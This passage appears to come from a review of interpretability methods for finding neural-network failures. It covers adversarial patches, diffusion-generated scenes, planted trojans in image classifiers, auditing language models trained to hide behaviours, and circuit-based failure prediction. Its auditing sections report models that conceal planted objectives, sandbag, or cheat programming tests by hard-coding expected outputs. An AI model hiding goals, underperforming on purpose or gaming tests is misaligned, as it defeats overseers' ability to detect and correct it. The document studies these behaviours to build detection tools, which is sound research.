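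Pieces of real pictures of the target class, selected just as strictly, were slightly better at fooling the classifier than SNAFUE's images as a whole, but SNAFUE finds objects that people would not have thought to try. For example, pasting young children into pictures of a bicycle built for two makes the classifier label them "tricycle", which Casper and colleagues attribute to a bias in the training photographs. They think other mistakes come from how the network represents things. It appears to treat black and white birds like killer whales, parallel lines like spatulas, and red or orange cars like fiddler crabs.

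It is unclear how much of SNAFUE's success comes from matching activations. Screening more natural images improved the results, but varying the number of synthetic patches from four to 64 made little difference. Casper and colleagues attribute this to the synthetic patches for a given pair being largely redundant. If so, the patches may all miss the same weaknesses. Screening 300 random images would be a useful control, since a few would probably work by chance.

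The method did much worse on unrelated classes. Casper and colleagues tried to make the classifier mistake ten kinds of clothing for ten traffic-related objects, such as street signs and fire engines, because a vehicle that overlooks a pedestrian could cause an accident. Of 1,000 natural images, only one fooled the classifier at least half the time, although 54% did so on at least one photograph.

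Most of the synthetic patches for the same pairs worked on more than half of the photographs. They must have had some property that the closest natural images lacked, such as a hidden pattern or a combination of shapes and colours found in no image in the collection. Naming the object in such a patch would therefore leave out much of what made it work.

A person also has to identify what the ten final images have in common, which can be hard. When the attack made the classifier mistake a redbone for a vizsla, another brown breed of dog, the images included brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and it was not clear which of these mattered.

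Casper and colleagues used one model to caption each image and ChatGPT to summarise the captions. This worked well for cats and children. For the black and white birds, the summary mentioned birds but not their colours, though the colours may be why the classifier confuses them with killer whales. For the parallel lines, ChatGPT found no common theme.

### Whole scenes from diffusion models

Two later groups of researchers criticised pasted patches and generated whole scenes instead. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, considered the results of pasting hard to understand. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, objected that a patch usually makes the picture unrealistic because it doesn't fit the rest of the scene.

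Many newer methods do this with diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, often following a text prompt. Most of this work concerns images. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) reports that diffusion-based attacks on text classifiers remain almost unexplored.

Wiles and colleagues looked for a classifier's mistakes without needing access to its weights. They generated many pictures of a class, collected those that the classifier got wrong, and had a captioning model describe them. They then generated new pictures from each description to test whether the details in it made the mistake more common. A ResNet-50 classifier labelled 0.0014% of generated pictures of flies as "bee". When the prompt put the fly on a flower, the rate rose to 0.72%, about 500 times as high. Real photographs from an internet search produced similar failures.

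This procedure tests each description against a baseline, which the traffic-light example lacked. The classifier still made this mistake on fewer than 1% of the pictures of flies on flowers, so although the description identifies a condition that makes a rare mistake much more common, it would be a poor way to predict the label of any particular picture.

DiG-IN, the method of Augustin and colleagues, uses gradients to search for pictures on which two classifiers disagree. It adjusts the diffusion model's starting noise and its internal representation of the prompt to maximise

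$$p_f(y\mid x)-p_g(y\mid x)$$

where $p_f$ and $p_g$ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to class $y$ for the generated picture $x$. They compared CLIP with a classifier trained on ImageNet. CLIP labelled a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon", and a stone bridge "steel arch bridge".

Augustin and colleagues think these errors arise because CLIP compares a picture with the words of a class name, and a picture can match several of the words without showing the right object. They found real photographs that caused the same mistakes. CLIP also labelled 14% of ImageNet's test pictures of viaducts as "steel arch bridge".

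A realistic picture can still fool a classifier through an invisible pattern. Collins, French and colleagues (2025) warn in *NatADiff* that simply adding the classifier's gradient to the diffusion process may produce almost the same picture as without it, plus a small pixel-level perturbation.

To fix this, they average the classifier's output over transformed copies of the picture, which weakens patterns that depend on exact pixel positions. They also guide the diffusion model partly towards a prompt that names both classes, such as "banana and burger", so that visible features of the wrong class appear.

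Collins and colleagues checked whether pictures made to fool ResNet-50 would also fool other classifiers. With similar classes as targets, their pictures fooled Inception-v3 68.3% of the time and a large vision transformer 45.3% of the time, compared with 42.5% and 29.7% for pictures from the simpler method. Features that fool several networks are more likely to be visible things that all of them have learned to rely on. However, these rates count every picture whose label differs from the intended class as a success. Some of the pictures may really contain a banana, in which case the label "banana" would not really be a mistake. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that visual defects inflated the success rate of one set of attacks on the vision transformer.

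Diffusion models can also make a synthetic patch easier to interpret. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes an entry called FEUD, designed to help people find flaws that the organisers had planted in a network. FEUD synthesises a patch, uses CLIP to describe it in words, and then uses a diffusion model to redraw it from the patch and the description. The redrawn picture looks more like a real object, but it has to be tested separately to see whether it still fools the network.

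The closest successor to SNAFUE is a method for models that answer questions about images, which Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) introduced in *DASH*. It looks for pictures that make a model answer "yes" to a question such as "Can you see a leopard in this image?" when there is no leopard. The search adjusts the input $c$ of a diffusion model, which produces the picture $q(c)$, to minimise

$$-\log p_{\text{model}}(\text{"Yes"}\mid q(c))-\log\big(1-p_{\text{detector}}(\text{leopard}\mid q(c))\big)$$

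The second term uses a separate object detector to keep leopards out of the picture, much as the disguise terms keep a patch from resembling its target. DASH then retrieves similar real images from a collection of billions and keeps those that also fool the model without triggering the detector. It retrieves 50 more images similar to each of these to check that the mistake is systematic, then groups the successful images into clusters. People checked 3,800 images for one model and found that 5.2% did contain the object and 7.8% were ambiguous.

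Augustin and colleagues also ran the procedure without the optimised pictures. For each of 380 objects, a language model guessed 50 scenes that might cause the mistake, and DASH retrieved real images that matched the guesses. The full method started from the same guesses but optimised a picture from each one, so only the full method used the model under test to choose what to search for.

| Model | Clusters from guesses alone | Clusters after optimisation |
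|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 1,892 | 3,895 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna | 3,632 | 4,632 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Mistral | 2,001 | 3,229 |

Guessing alone uncovered many mistakes, so finding mistakes does not necessarily reveal much about the model. The optimised pictures uncovered more, including some that few people would have predicted. For the object "dam" on one of the models, guessing led to waterfalls and other water, while optimisation also led to cartoon frogs, orange leaves, bare feet and a park bench.

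These clusters are good evidence about which pictures cause a mistake, but they don't explain why it happens. PaliGemma, for instance, mistakenly detected a leopard in many photographs of beads. Augustin and colleagues point out that some beads have a leopard pattern and are called "leopard beads", which might have created the association. However, the beads in the photographs were a different kind.

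## Do interpretability tools help people find planted flaws?

It is hard to check whether leopard-patterned beads explain PaliGemma's mistake, because nobody knows exactly what the model learned from its training data. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a flaw themselves. If they train a classifier to label any picture containing a fork "cicada", they know the trigger is a fork, and they can count how often an interpretability tool helps people identify it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark from 12 such flaws, called trojans. Like many real bugs, a trojan doesn't show up on a test set unless the data happens to contain the trigger.

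### Planting the trojans

Casper and colleagues altered a small share of ImageNet's training pictures and trained a ResNet50 classifier on the result for two more rounds. They planted three types of trojan:

- For a patch trojan, they pasted a small image into one picture in 3,000 and changed the label. They varied the patch's colour and position, and blurred its edges so that the network wouldn't just learn to detect sharp edges.
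- For a style trojan, they redrew one picture in 3,000 in the style of another image, such as a photograph of jellybeans.
- For a natural-object trojan, they left the pixels alone. They used a detector to find pictures that already contained the object, and relabelled about one picture in 1,500.

| Trigger | Type | Works on | Wrong label | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley face | patch | any picture | bullfrog | 95.8% |
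| Clownfish | patch | any picture | albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | patch | wallets | orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | patch | red wolves | goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar | style | any picture | vizsla | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | style | any picture | ice cream | 100% |
| Jellybeans | style | piggy banks | ruler | 96.0% |
| Wood grain | style | ladles | capuchin | 82.0% |
| Fork | natural object | any picture | cicada | 30.8% |
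| Apple | natural object | any picture | bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | natural object | any picture | cellphone | 37.2% |
| Donut | natural object | any picture | spoonbill | 42.8% |

Four of the trojans depend on a combination of trigger and object. For example, a green star makes the network label a wallet "orangutan", but it should have no effect on other objects. To teach the network this, Casper and colleagues also added the star to pictures of other objects and left those labels unchanged. The natural-object trojans work less than half the time, but they may be the most realistic, because any network trained on ImageNet learns to associate forks with food in much the same way. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

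### Attribution maps and an edge detector

Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution methods on pictures that contained a patch trigger. This gave the methods a large advantage, because someone looking for an unknown bug usually has no such picture. A good attribution map should be bright over the patch and dark elsewhere, so they measured the correlation between each map and a mask with the value 1 on the patch and 0 everywhere else. For comparison, they used an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in the picture and does not use the network.

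Most of the methods did not clearly beat the edge detector. Only occlusion beat it consistently, on both ResNet50 and a second network. Five others, including LIME and the plain gradient, beat it on average, but not by much. Occlusion covers one region of the picture at a time and measures how much the output changes, which suits a compact patch. It is known to do worse on very small features, very large ones and groups of features.

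Correlation with a mask of the whole patch is a rather strict measure. If the network recognised the smiley face by its eyes, a map that was bright only on the eyes would be correct but would correlate weakly with the mask. Even so, a method that uses the network's weights should locate the trigger better than one that uses no information about the network.

### Pictures of the trigger

The second test used nine methods that synthesise or retrieve pictures without needing an example of the trigger. They included four versions of feature visualisation, Brown and colleagues' adversarial patches, feature-level adversaries and SNAFUE. Each method produced 100 pictures for each trojan, and Casper and colleagues kept the ten that best met the method's objective.

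They showed these pictures to 1,000 people in ten surveys, one for each of the nine methods and one that combined them all. For each trojan, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The wrong options were similar to the right one in colour or meaning.

No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time on average. The best four were SNAFUE, two versions of feature-level adversaries, and one version of feature visualisation applied to the wrong label's output. People did best when shown the pictures from all nine methods, but the improvement could be due to chance. None of the methods succeeded on the style trojans.

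Feature visualisation did worse when Casper and colleagues applied it to neurons inside the network. They doubled the activation of each neuron in the layer before the output, chose the ten neurons that most raised the wrong label's logit, and synthesised a picture for each. They suggest it did poorly because a network usually recognises a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, and because pictures of several neurons contain many features unrelated to the trigger. The way they chose the neurons may also have contributed. They used ordinary photographs, on which a neuron that responded only to the smiley face would have zero activation. Doubling that activation would have no effect, so they would have missed the neuron.

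SNAFUE had a different weakness. When Casper and colleagues added the four patch triggers themselves to the collection it searches, only two appeared among its ten best images.

### Is the benchmark too easy?

Casper and colleagues point out that planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong association between the trigger and the output, so trojans may be much easier to find than real bugs. The tests also gave the methods the wrong label that the trojan causes, and the original class if the trojan depended on it. Someone checking a real classifier wouldn't know which of 1,000 labels to investigate.

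Multiple choice makes the task easier still, because the right answer is always on the list. It can even make a useless method appear to work. One method, TABOR, produced pictures that looked like random noise, but Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise sometimes resembled the right option slightly more than the others. With 100 people per survey, the standard error for each trojan is up to five percentage points, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

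A 2024 competition partly addressed the objection about multiple choice by letting entrants try to name four secret natural-object triggers by any method, without a list of options. The organisers also challenged entrants to beat the best method in the original benchmark, which they reported had led people to the right trigger 49% of the time. Yun and colleagues set a new record with a modified version of feature-level adversaries.

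| Entry | Spoon (label "lawn mower") | Carrot ("drum") | Chair ("coho salmon") | Potted plant ("punching bag") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | spoon | barrel | white dog | boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | spoon | carrot | chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | spoon | basket | chair | potted plant |
| TextCAVs | spoon | carrot | chair | potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 (Yun and colleagues) | wooden spoon | carrot | chair | flowerpot |

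Some of SNAFUE's wrong guesses were probably things that the network would associate with the label even without a trojan. A barrel looks like a drum, for example, and boxing gloves often appear near punching bags. The two entries that named all four triggers could exclude such associations because they compared the trojaned network with a normal one. One of them, TextCAVs, converts a word's CLIP vector into a direction in the classifier's activations and uses the gradient to measure how strongly that direction supports a label. It does this for a long list of words in both networks and picks out the words that matter only to the trojaned one. Someone looking for a natural bug may not have a clean network for comparison.

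Casper and colleagues conclude from the two rounds that researchers now have methods for finding all the patch and natural-object trojans, but still none for the style trojans.

### Noticing that something is wrong

The people in these tests knew that a trojan existed. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, asked whether explanations would reveal that a network was abnormal in the first place. They trained 12 normal ResNet-50 classifiers that differed only in their random starting points, and collected 24 abnormal ones. They then applied five explanation methods to all of them. If $z$ is a method's picture for an abnormal network and $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are its pictures for the normal ones, its anomaly score is

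$$A=\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d(z,z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}d(z_i,z_j)}$$

where $d$ measures how different two pictures would look to a person. A score well above 1 means that the abnormal network's picture differs from the normal ones more than they differ from each other. Denain and Steinhardt averaged the score over 50 photographs, and counted a network as detected if its average was higher than that of every normal network.

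All five methods detected most of the networks with obviously reduced accuracy, such as those trained on noisy pictures. The table shows how many of the subtler cases they detected. "Printed numbers" means that some training pictures had the number of the correct class printed in the corner.

| Method | Trojans (6 networks) | Printed numbers (4) | Blurred faces in training (1) | One class missing from training (3) |
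|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures (a form of feature visualisation) | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The networks in the last column were each trained without one class (backpack, academic gown or Welsh springer spaniel) and misclassified every picture of that class. None of the methods detected any of the missing classes.

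Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether the anomaly score was higher for the pictures on which a network misbehaved. For trojans, all four attribution methods separated these pictures from ordinary ones almost perfectly. Integrated gradients did so for all six trojaned networks, although it had detected only one of the six from ordinary photographs. This makes sense because a trojaned network behaves almost normally until the trigger appears, and its attribution maps may also look normal until then. Attribution can therefore help much more when someone already has a suspicious picture. For the other subtle flaws, many results were close to chance even on the pictures where the network misbehaved.

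### Hidden behaviours in language models

Researchers now run similar tests on language models. They train a model to behave in some unusual way without admitting it, and an auditor then tries to discover the behaviour. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes a harmless case in which a model was trained to hint at the word "smile" without ever using it. A sparse autoencoder feature for "smile" was strongly active while the model wrote its hints.

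In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a secret without revealing it, then asked another language model to guess each secret. Sparse autoencoders consistently improved the guesses, as did the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into the words the model would predict if it stopped there. But the best methods used only the models' inputs and outputs.

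Human teams have had mixed results. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective. They used sparse autoencoders along with several other techniques, so their success can't be credited to interpretability alone. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team tried to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. It classified one of five correctly, and two of five once it could also train the models. Tools that read the models' activations showed promise, but the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

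AI agents can repeat such exercises many times. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent used interpretability tools to hypothesise that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model. A single success doesn't show whether the agent would have found the behaviour without the tools.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison on 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or promoting themselves. An agent ran 16 times for each model and tool. In each run, it could talk to the model and use that one additional tool, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

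With conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best three tools, which had a second language model write many varied inputs for the target, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. The effect of interpretability tools depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models. They taught some models a behaviour through documents describing it and others through example conversations, then trained all of them not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. With the weaker method, average success across five interpretability tools rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models and hardly changed on the conversation-trained ones. With the stronger method, it fell by about four percentage points on both kinds.

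Interpretability tools can look much more useful in individual cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever a user mentioned specific legislation. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs without tools and in eight of 16 with sparse autoencoders, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. However, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with two of the tools that only generated inputs.

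### Why the tools often don't help

Sometimes a tool provides the right clue but the agent fails to use it. One of Sheshadri and colleagues' models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. Sparse autoencoder features referred to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Tools can also distract the agent. One tool, meant to make models more honest by altering their activations, often made them confess to faults they didn't have and lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%.

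In other cases, the output doesn't contain the clue. Zhong and colleagues examined what the tools had measured in their small models with hidden decision rules. For models that decided whether to buy a car, 47% of the variation in the logit lens's scores depended on which fact was being scored, such as the car's colour, and another 2% depended on whether the rule used that fact. For relevance patching, a gradient-based method, the figures were 3% and 56%. The logit lens mostly reflected what was in the input, while relevance patching reflected what the model did with it. This helps to explain why only gradient-based methods reliably improved predictions.

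Barez and colleagues likewise report that activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, have not clearly helped auditing agents.

### Does it matter how the behaviour was planted?

A tool's success can depend more on how researchers planted a behaviour than on the behaviour itself. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in discussions of the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often.

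The models still differed greatly in how easy they were to interpret. With activation oracles, an investigator identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. Szablewski and colleagues then trained new models on the outputs of the old ones to pass on the quirks. The new models displayed the quirks about as often, but the investigator's success rate fell to 16.3%. Quirks that the researchers had worked into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise, were also among the hardest to find. As in the trojan competition, comparing the model with a version that lacked the quirk generally gave the best results.

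*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports one of the clearest successes, which also relied on comparison. One of the planted objectives was to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. The method removed whatever a panel of reference models could account for and trained a sparse autoencoder on the rest. The feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. However, the ranking compared text that displayed the objective with text that didn't, so whoever ran it already had to know what to look for.

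Which tools help can also depend on the planted behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models for clinical use. All three interpretability tools helped an agent find racial bias, but one of them made the agent worse at finding age bias.

A model may rarely or never display the behaviour planted in it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to display its planted behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts, and clearly more often than an unaltered model did. If an auditor fails to find a behaviour that the model rarely displays, the tool may not be at fault.

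### Behaviours that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested interpretability tools on behaviours that had arisen naturally. An AI agent looked for odd responses and edited the prompts to find what caused them. For example, one prompt showed the language model Gemma a function with the call `randomNum(10, 2)`, which returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only one of 30 responses contained the mistake, so the original names had evidently misled Gemma.

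Karvonen and colleagues then asked a second agent to predict whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour. The agent could read the original conversation, and in some trials it could also use activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. None of these tools improved its predictions, although all three had helped auditors find planted behaviours. This held for both models they studied and for agents from three companies. The agent could not use tools that alter activations, because doing so would come close to running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict.

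They think planted behaviours are easier because they leave traces that don't belong in the conversation. If a feature for "smile" is active when nobody has mentioned smiling, an auditor has an obvious clue. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something already in the prompt, such as the names "max" and "min", so seeing it in a tool's output isn't surprising. The tools nearly always described both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the tool that writes descriptions explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

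## Can a circuit analysis predict where a language model will fail?

The tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested rarely connected a behaviour with its cause. A circuit is a claim about that cause, specifying which components of a model carry out a task and how. If the claim is right, researchers should be able to work out which inputs will make those components fail. Several circuit studies explain known mistakes, and a few predict new ones.

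### Three-letter acronyms

*Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) proposes a four-step method and tries it on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 117 million parameters.

The first step is to define a task and a way to score it. They chose three-letter acronyms. Given "The Chief Executive Officer (CE", the model should predict "O". They built acronyms from a list of 91,000 nouns, kept only words that the model reads as a single token, and studied only the third letter. If $\ell_a$ is the logit of the correct letter $a$, the score is

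$$\ell_a-\max_{b\ne a}\ell_b$$

where $b$ runs over the other capital letters. A negative score means that some wrong letter has beaten the right one.

The second step was to find the circuit. They applied resample ablation to each of the model's 144 attention heads in turn, taking the substitute outputs from a run with a different third word. The score fell most when they ablated heads 8.11, 9.9 and 10.10 (the first number is the layer and the second is the head). Further experiments suggested that these heads attend to the third word and copy its capital letter.

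The third step is to search for inputs on which the model fails. Gradients can't be applied to words directly, so the search works on a vector that represents the third word. Each iteration finds the real noun whose vector is nearest, computes the gradient of a loss there, and moves the search vector in the direction that favours a wrong letter. García-Carrasco and colleagues repeated this until they had 1,000 acronyms that the model got wrong. Third words beginning with A were about six times as common among these as in the original data, and words beginning with S about three times as common.

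The last step is to find the components responsible. A model's logits are approximately a sum of contributions from its parts, so the amount that a head adds to the logit of letter $k$ is

$$W_U[k]\cdot h$$

where $h$ is the head's output and $W_U[k]$ is the direction that the model reads as letter $k$. On the failing acronyms with A, all three heads pushed away from the correct letter, and head 10.10 pushed much harder than the others. Its output consistently favoured Q. The results for S were similar.

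This account is clear about where the mistake occurs, but it doesn't explain why the head favours Q. Ablating head 10.10 on the failing acronyms would show whether the model then gets them right. Measuring the error rate for each letter over the whole list of nouns would also help, because the search may reach some words more easily than others. The search can replace the entire third word, so it produces ordinary acronyms that the model gets wrong, not slight alterations of ones it gets right.

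García-Carrasco and colleagues found these failures by following gradients through the whole model, and used the circuit only afterwards to explain them. The description "these heads copy the capital letter of the third word" implies that A should work as well as any other letter. The failures were useful for correcting the explanation, but they did not confirm a prediction. Deriving a failing input from the circuit before running any search would be a stronger test.

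### Repeating the wrong name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, carried out a test of this stronger kind on the same model. They studied sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". Their circuit contains 26 attention heads, and its main steps are as follows:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that this name has already appeared.
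2. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the attention that later heads pay to "John".
3. These later heads, called name movers, attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

The circuit relies on only one of the names being repeated, so repeating both should cause errors. Wang and colleagues repeated both names by adding a short sentence about Mary. In one example, the first sentence introduces John and Mary, the second is "Mary had a good day", and the third describes John giving someone a bottle of milk but stops before the recipient's name. As a control, they used the same sentences with John's name in place of Mary's in the middle one.

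| Input | Correct name's logit minus the other's | Probability of the correct name | Wrong name scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 3.55 | 0.49 | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about John (control) | 3.64 | 0.59 | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about Mary (attack) | 1.23 | 0.36 | 23.4% |

The control shows that an extra sentence does no harm by itself. However, someone who knew nothing about the circuit could have predicted the same failure by guessing that the model favours whichever name has appeared less often. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people could have found these examples without the circuit, given enough effort.

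The circuit also predicted the direction of the effect better than its size. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues altered the information that reaches the name movers, and found that the difference between the two logits was roughly

$$2.31\,s_{\text{pos}}+0.99\,s_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $s_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 when the heads in the second step carry the correct information about where the repeated name first appeared, and −1 when that information is reversed. Likewise, $s_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 or −1 for information about which name was repeated, and 0 when the information concerns an unrelated name. If the extra "Mary" had cancelled both signals, the difference should have fallen to around zero, with the model favouring neither name. It fell only to 1.23, and the model still favoured the right name more than three-quarters of the time. Wang and colleagues don't fully understand why, but they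 noticed that the heads in the second step also attend to the second "Mary", a pattern that never arises in the sentences they used to find the circuit.

### Counting brackets by averaging

A more detailed circuit can allow more specific predictions. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes circuits easier to trace. In one task, the model has to close a simple list with "]" and a nested list with "]]".

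One part of the circuit detects opening brackets. An attention head then averages the detector's output over all the preceding text, attending about equally to every token. A second head produces "]]" if this average exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the detector outputs 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else, and the threshold is 0.15. A simple list of ten tokens with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1, so the model correctly writes "]". A nested list of ten tokens with two opening brackets has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly writes "]]". If the nested list grows to 20 tokens without any new brackets, the average falls to 0.1 and the model wrongly writes "]". A stray opening bracket before a simple list may raise the average above the threshold, so that the model wrongly writes "]]".

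Gao and colleagues derived both attacks from the circuit, and both worked. A code comment containing unmatched brackets made the model close a simple list with "]]", and very long nested lists made it write "]". The long-list failure occurred in the full model as well as in the isolated circuit, and it closely tracked the drop in the activation that represents the average. Ordinary transformers of similar ability failed on long lists too.

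Long lists are probably difficult for many small models, so failure on them would be fairly weak evidence by itself. The two attacks together are more convincing because they cause opposite mistakes, and a single mechanism explains both. A further test would be to add stray opening brackets before a long nested list, which should restore the correct answer if the average is responsible.

### A puzzle-playing network whose plans fade

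Reverse-engineering has also explained failures in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found an internal plan that predicts the network's moves about 50 steps ahead. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then explained how the network builds this plan.

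For each direction, the network has several grids of activations that match the squares of the board. A high activation in a "right" grid means that a box on that square will move right. The network extends a path forwards from each box and backwards from each target, one square per operation. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it. When two paths compete for the same box, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

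The network learned on 10 × 10 boards and can solve some larger ones, but the earlier study had shown that people could easily build larger levels that defeat it. For example, it solves a level with a long zig-zag corridor up to 15 × 15 and fails at every larger size. The mechanism explains this failure, because the activations weaken as the path gets longer, until the plan disappears before its two ends meet. To counter this, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2, and the network then solved zig-zag levels up to 25 × 25. A larger multiplier can help on bigger boards, but it may also make the activations chaotic.

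The failing levels were found before the mechanism, so they are not predictions from it. The repair is a prediction from the mechanism, and Casper counts both attacks and edits based on an interpretation as rigorous tests.

Taufeeque and colleagues predicted another failure and tested the prediction inside the network. By their account, the network usually finds the shortest path because shorter paths connect first, not because it directly favors them. To test this, they started the network with two partly built plans, one for a path of 13 squares and one for a path of seven, each with two squares left to complete. The network chose the longer path. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter.

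This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it isn't an adversarial example, because the researchers set the network's internal state directly. An adversarial example would require designing a board that leads the network into the same state.

### Explaining mistakes after they happen

A circuit can account for nearly all of a model's correct answers without explaining much about its mistakes. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how language models such as Llama3-8B answer prompts like "226 − 68 =". They found that the models rely on many neurons that each follow a simple rule, rather than on a general procedure like the one people learn at school. One neuron, for example, is active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. The model answers correctly when enough of these neurons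 raise the logit of the correct answer.

Their circuit reproduced 96% of the model's performance on a measure based on the correct answer's logit. To find out why the model fails on some problems, they compared 50 prompts that it answered correctly with 50 that it didn't. One hypothesis was that the failing prompts matched too few rules, but on average they matched slightly more than the successful ones. Another was that the rules gave the correct answer too little total support. Support was lower on average for the failing prompts, but the difference was so slight that it would be a poor predictor of which problems the model will get wrong.

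Part of the difficulty may be that support for the correct answer isn't enough to predict a failure. The model gives a wrong answer when the rules support it more than the correct one, so a better prediction would add up the support for every possible number. Nikankin and colleagues also built and evaluated the circuit using only prompts that the model answered correctly. This reduces noise, but it could leave out components that matter mainly when the model makes a mistake.

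Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced what determines whether Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question or says it can't. They replaced parts of the model with a transcoder with 30 million features and mapped how the features affected one another on individual prompts. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar people and topics suppress it. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the suppression is strong and the model answers "Basketball". When a user asks about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the model replies that it can't find a record of such a person. Artificially activating the "known answer" features made the model name an apparently random sport for Batkin.

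This account suggests that the model will invent answers when a name is familiar but the requested fact isn't. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

Lindsey and colleagues used this circuit to explain a mistake they had already seen. To test whether it can predict such mistakes, they could choose many names by how strongly these features respond to them, pair each name with an obscure question, and count the invented answers. They would also need a comparison set of names chosen only for being well known, because anyone might guess without the circuit that a model is more likely to invent answers about famous people. Researchers have applied similar analyses to chat models' refusals.

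### Backup heads, narrow tasks and larger models

Backup mechanisms like those in CLIP can prevent a failure that a correct circuit analysis would predict. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three main name movers at once, the difference between the two names' logits fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. One of these backups is head 10.10, which García-Carrasco and colleagues blamed for the mistakes with acronyms, and head 9.9 is one of the main name movers. The same heads evidently take part in more than one task, so a repair for acronyms could affect sentences about John and Mary.

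Wang and colleagues included eight backup heads in their circuit, then checked whether it was complete by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. Their outputs stayed close when the researchers removed heads at random or one type at a time. But when the researchers searched for combinations that would widen the gap, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. So even after finding the backup heads, they could not reliably predict what the model would do once part of the circuit stopped working. Researchers can also search for inputs on which a circuit and its model disagree.

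A circuit covers only the task used to find it. Wang and colleagues compared the logits of two names, and the wrong name had the higher logit in only 0.7% of ordinary sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of the same model on the same task, reports that the model was only 79.7% accurate. The results probably differ because the model often continues with a word that is neither name. A circuit that explains the choice between "John" and "Mary" does little to explain those mistakes.

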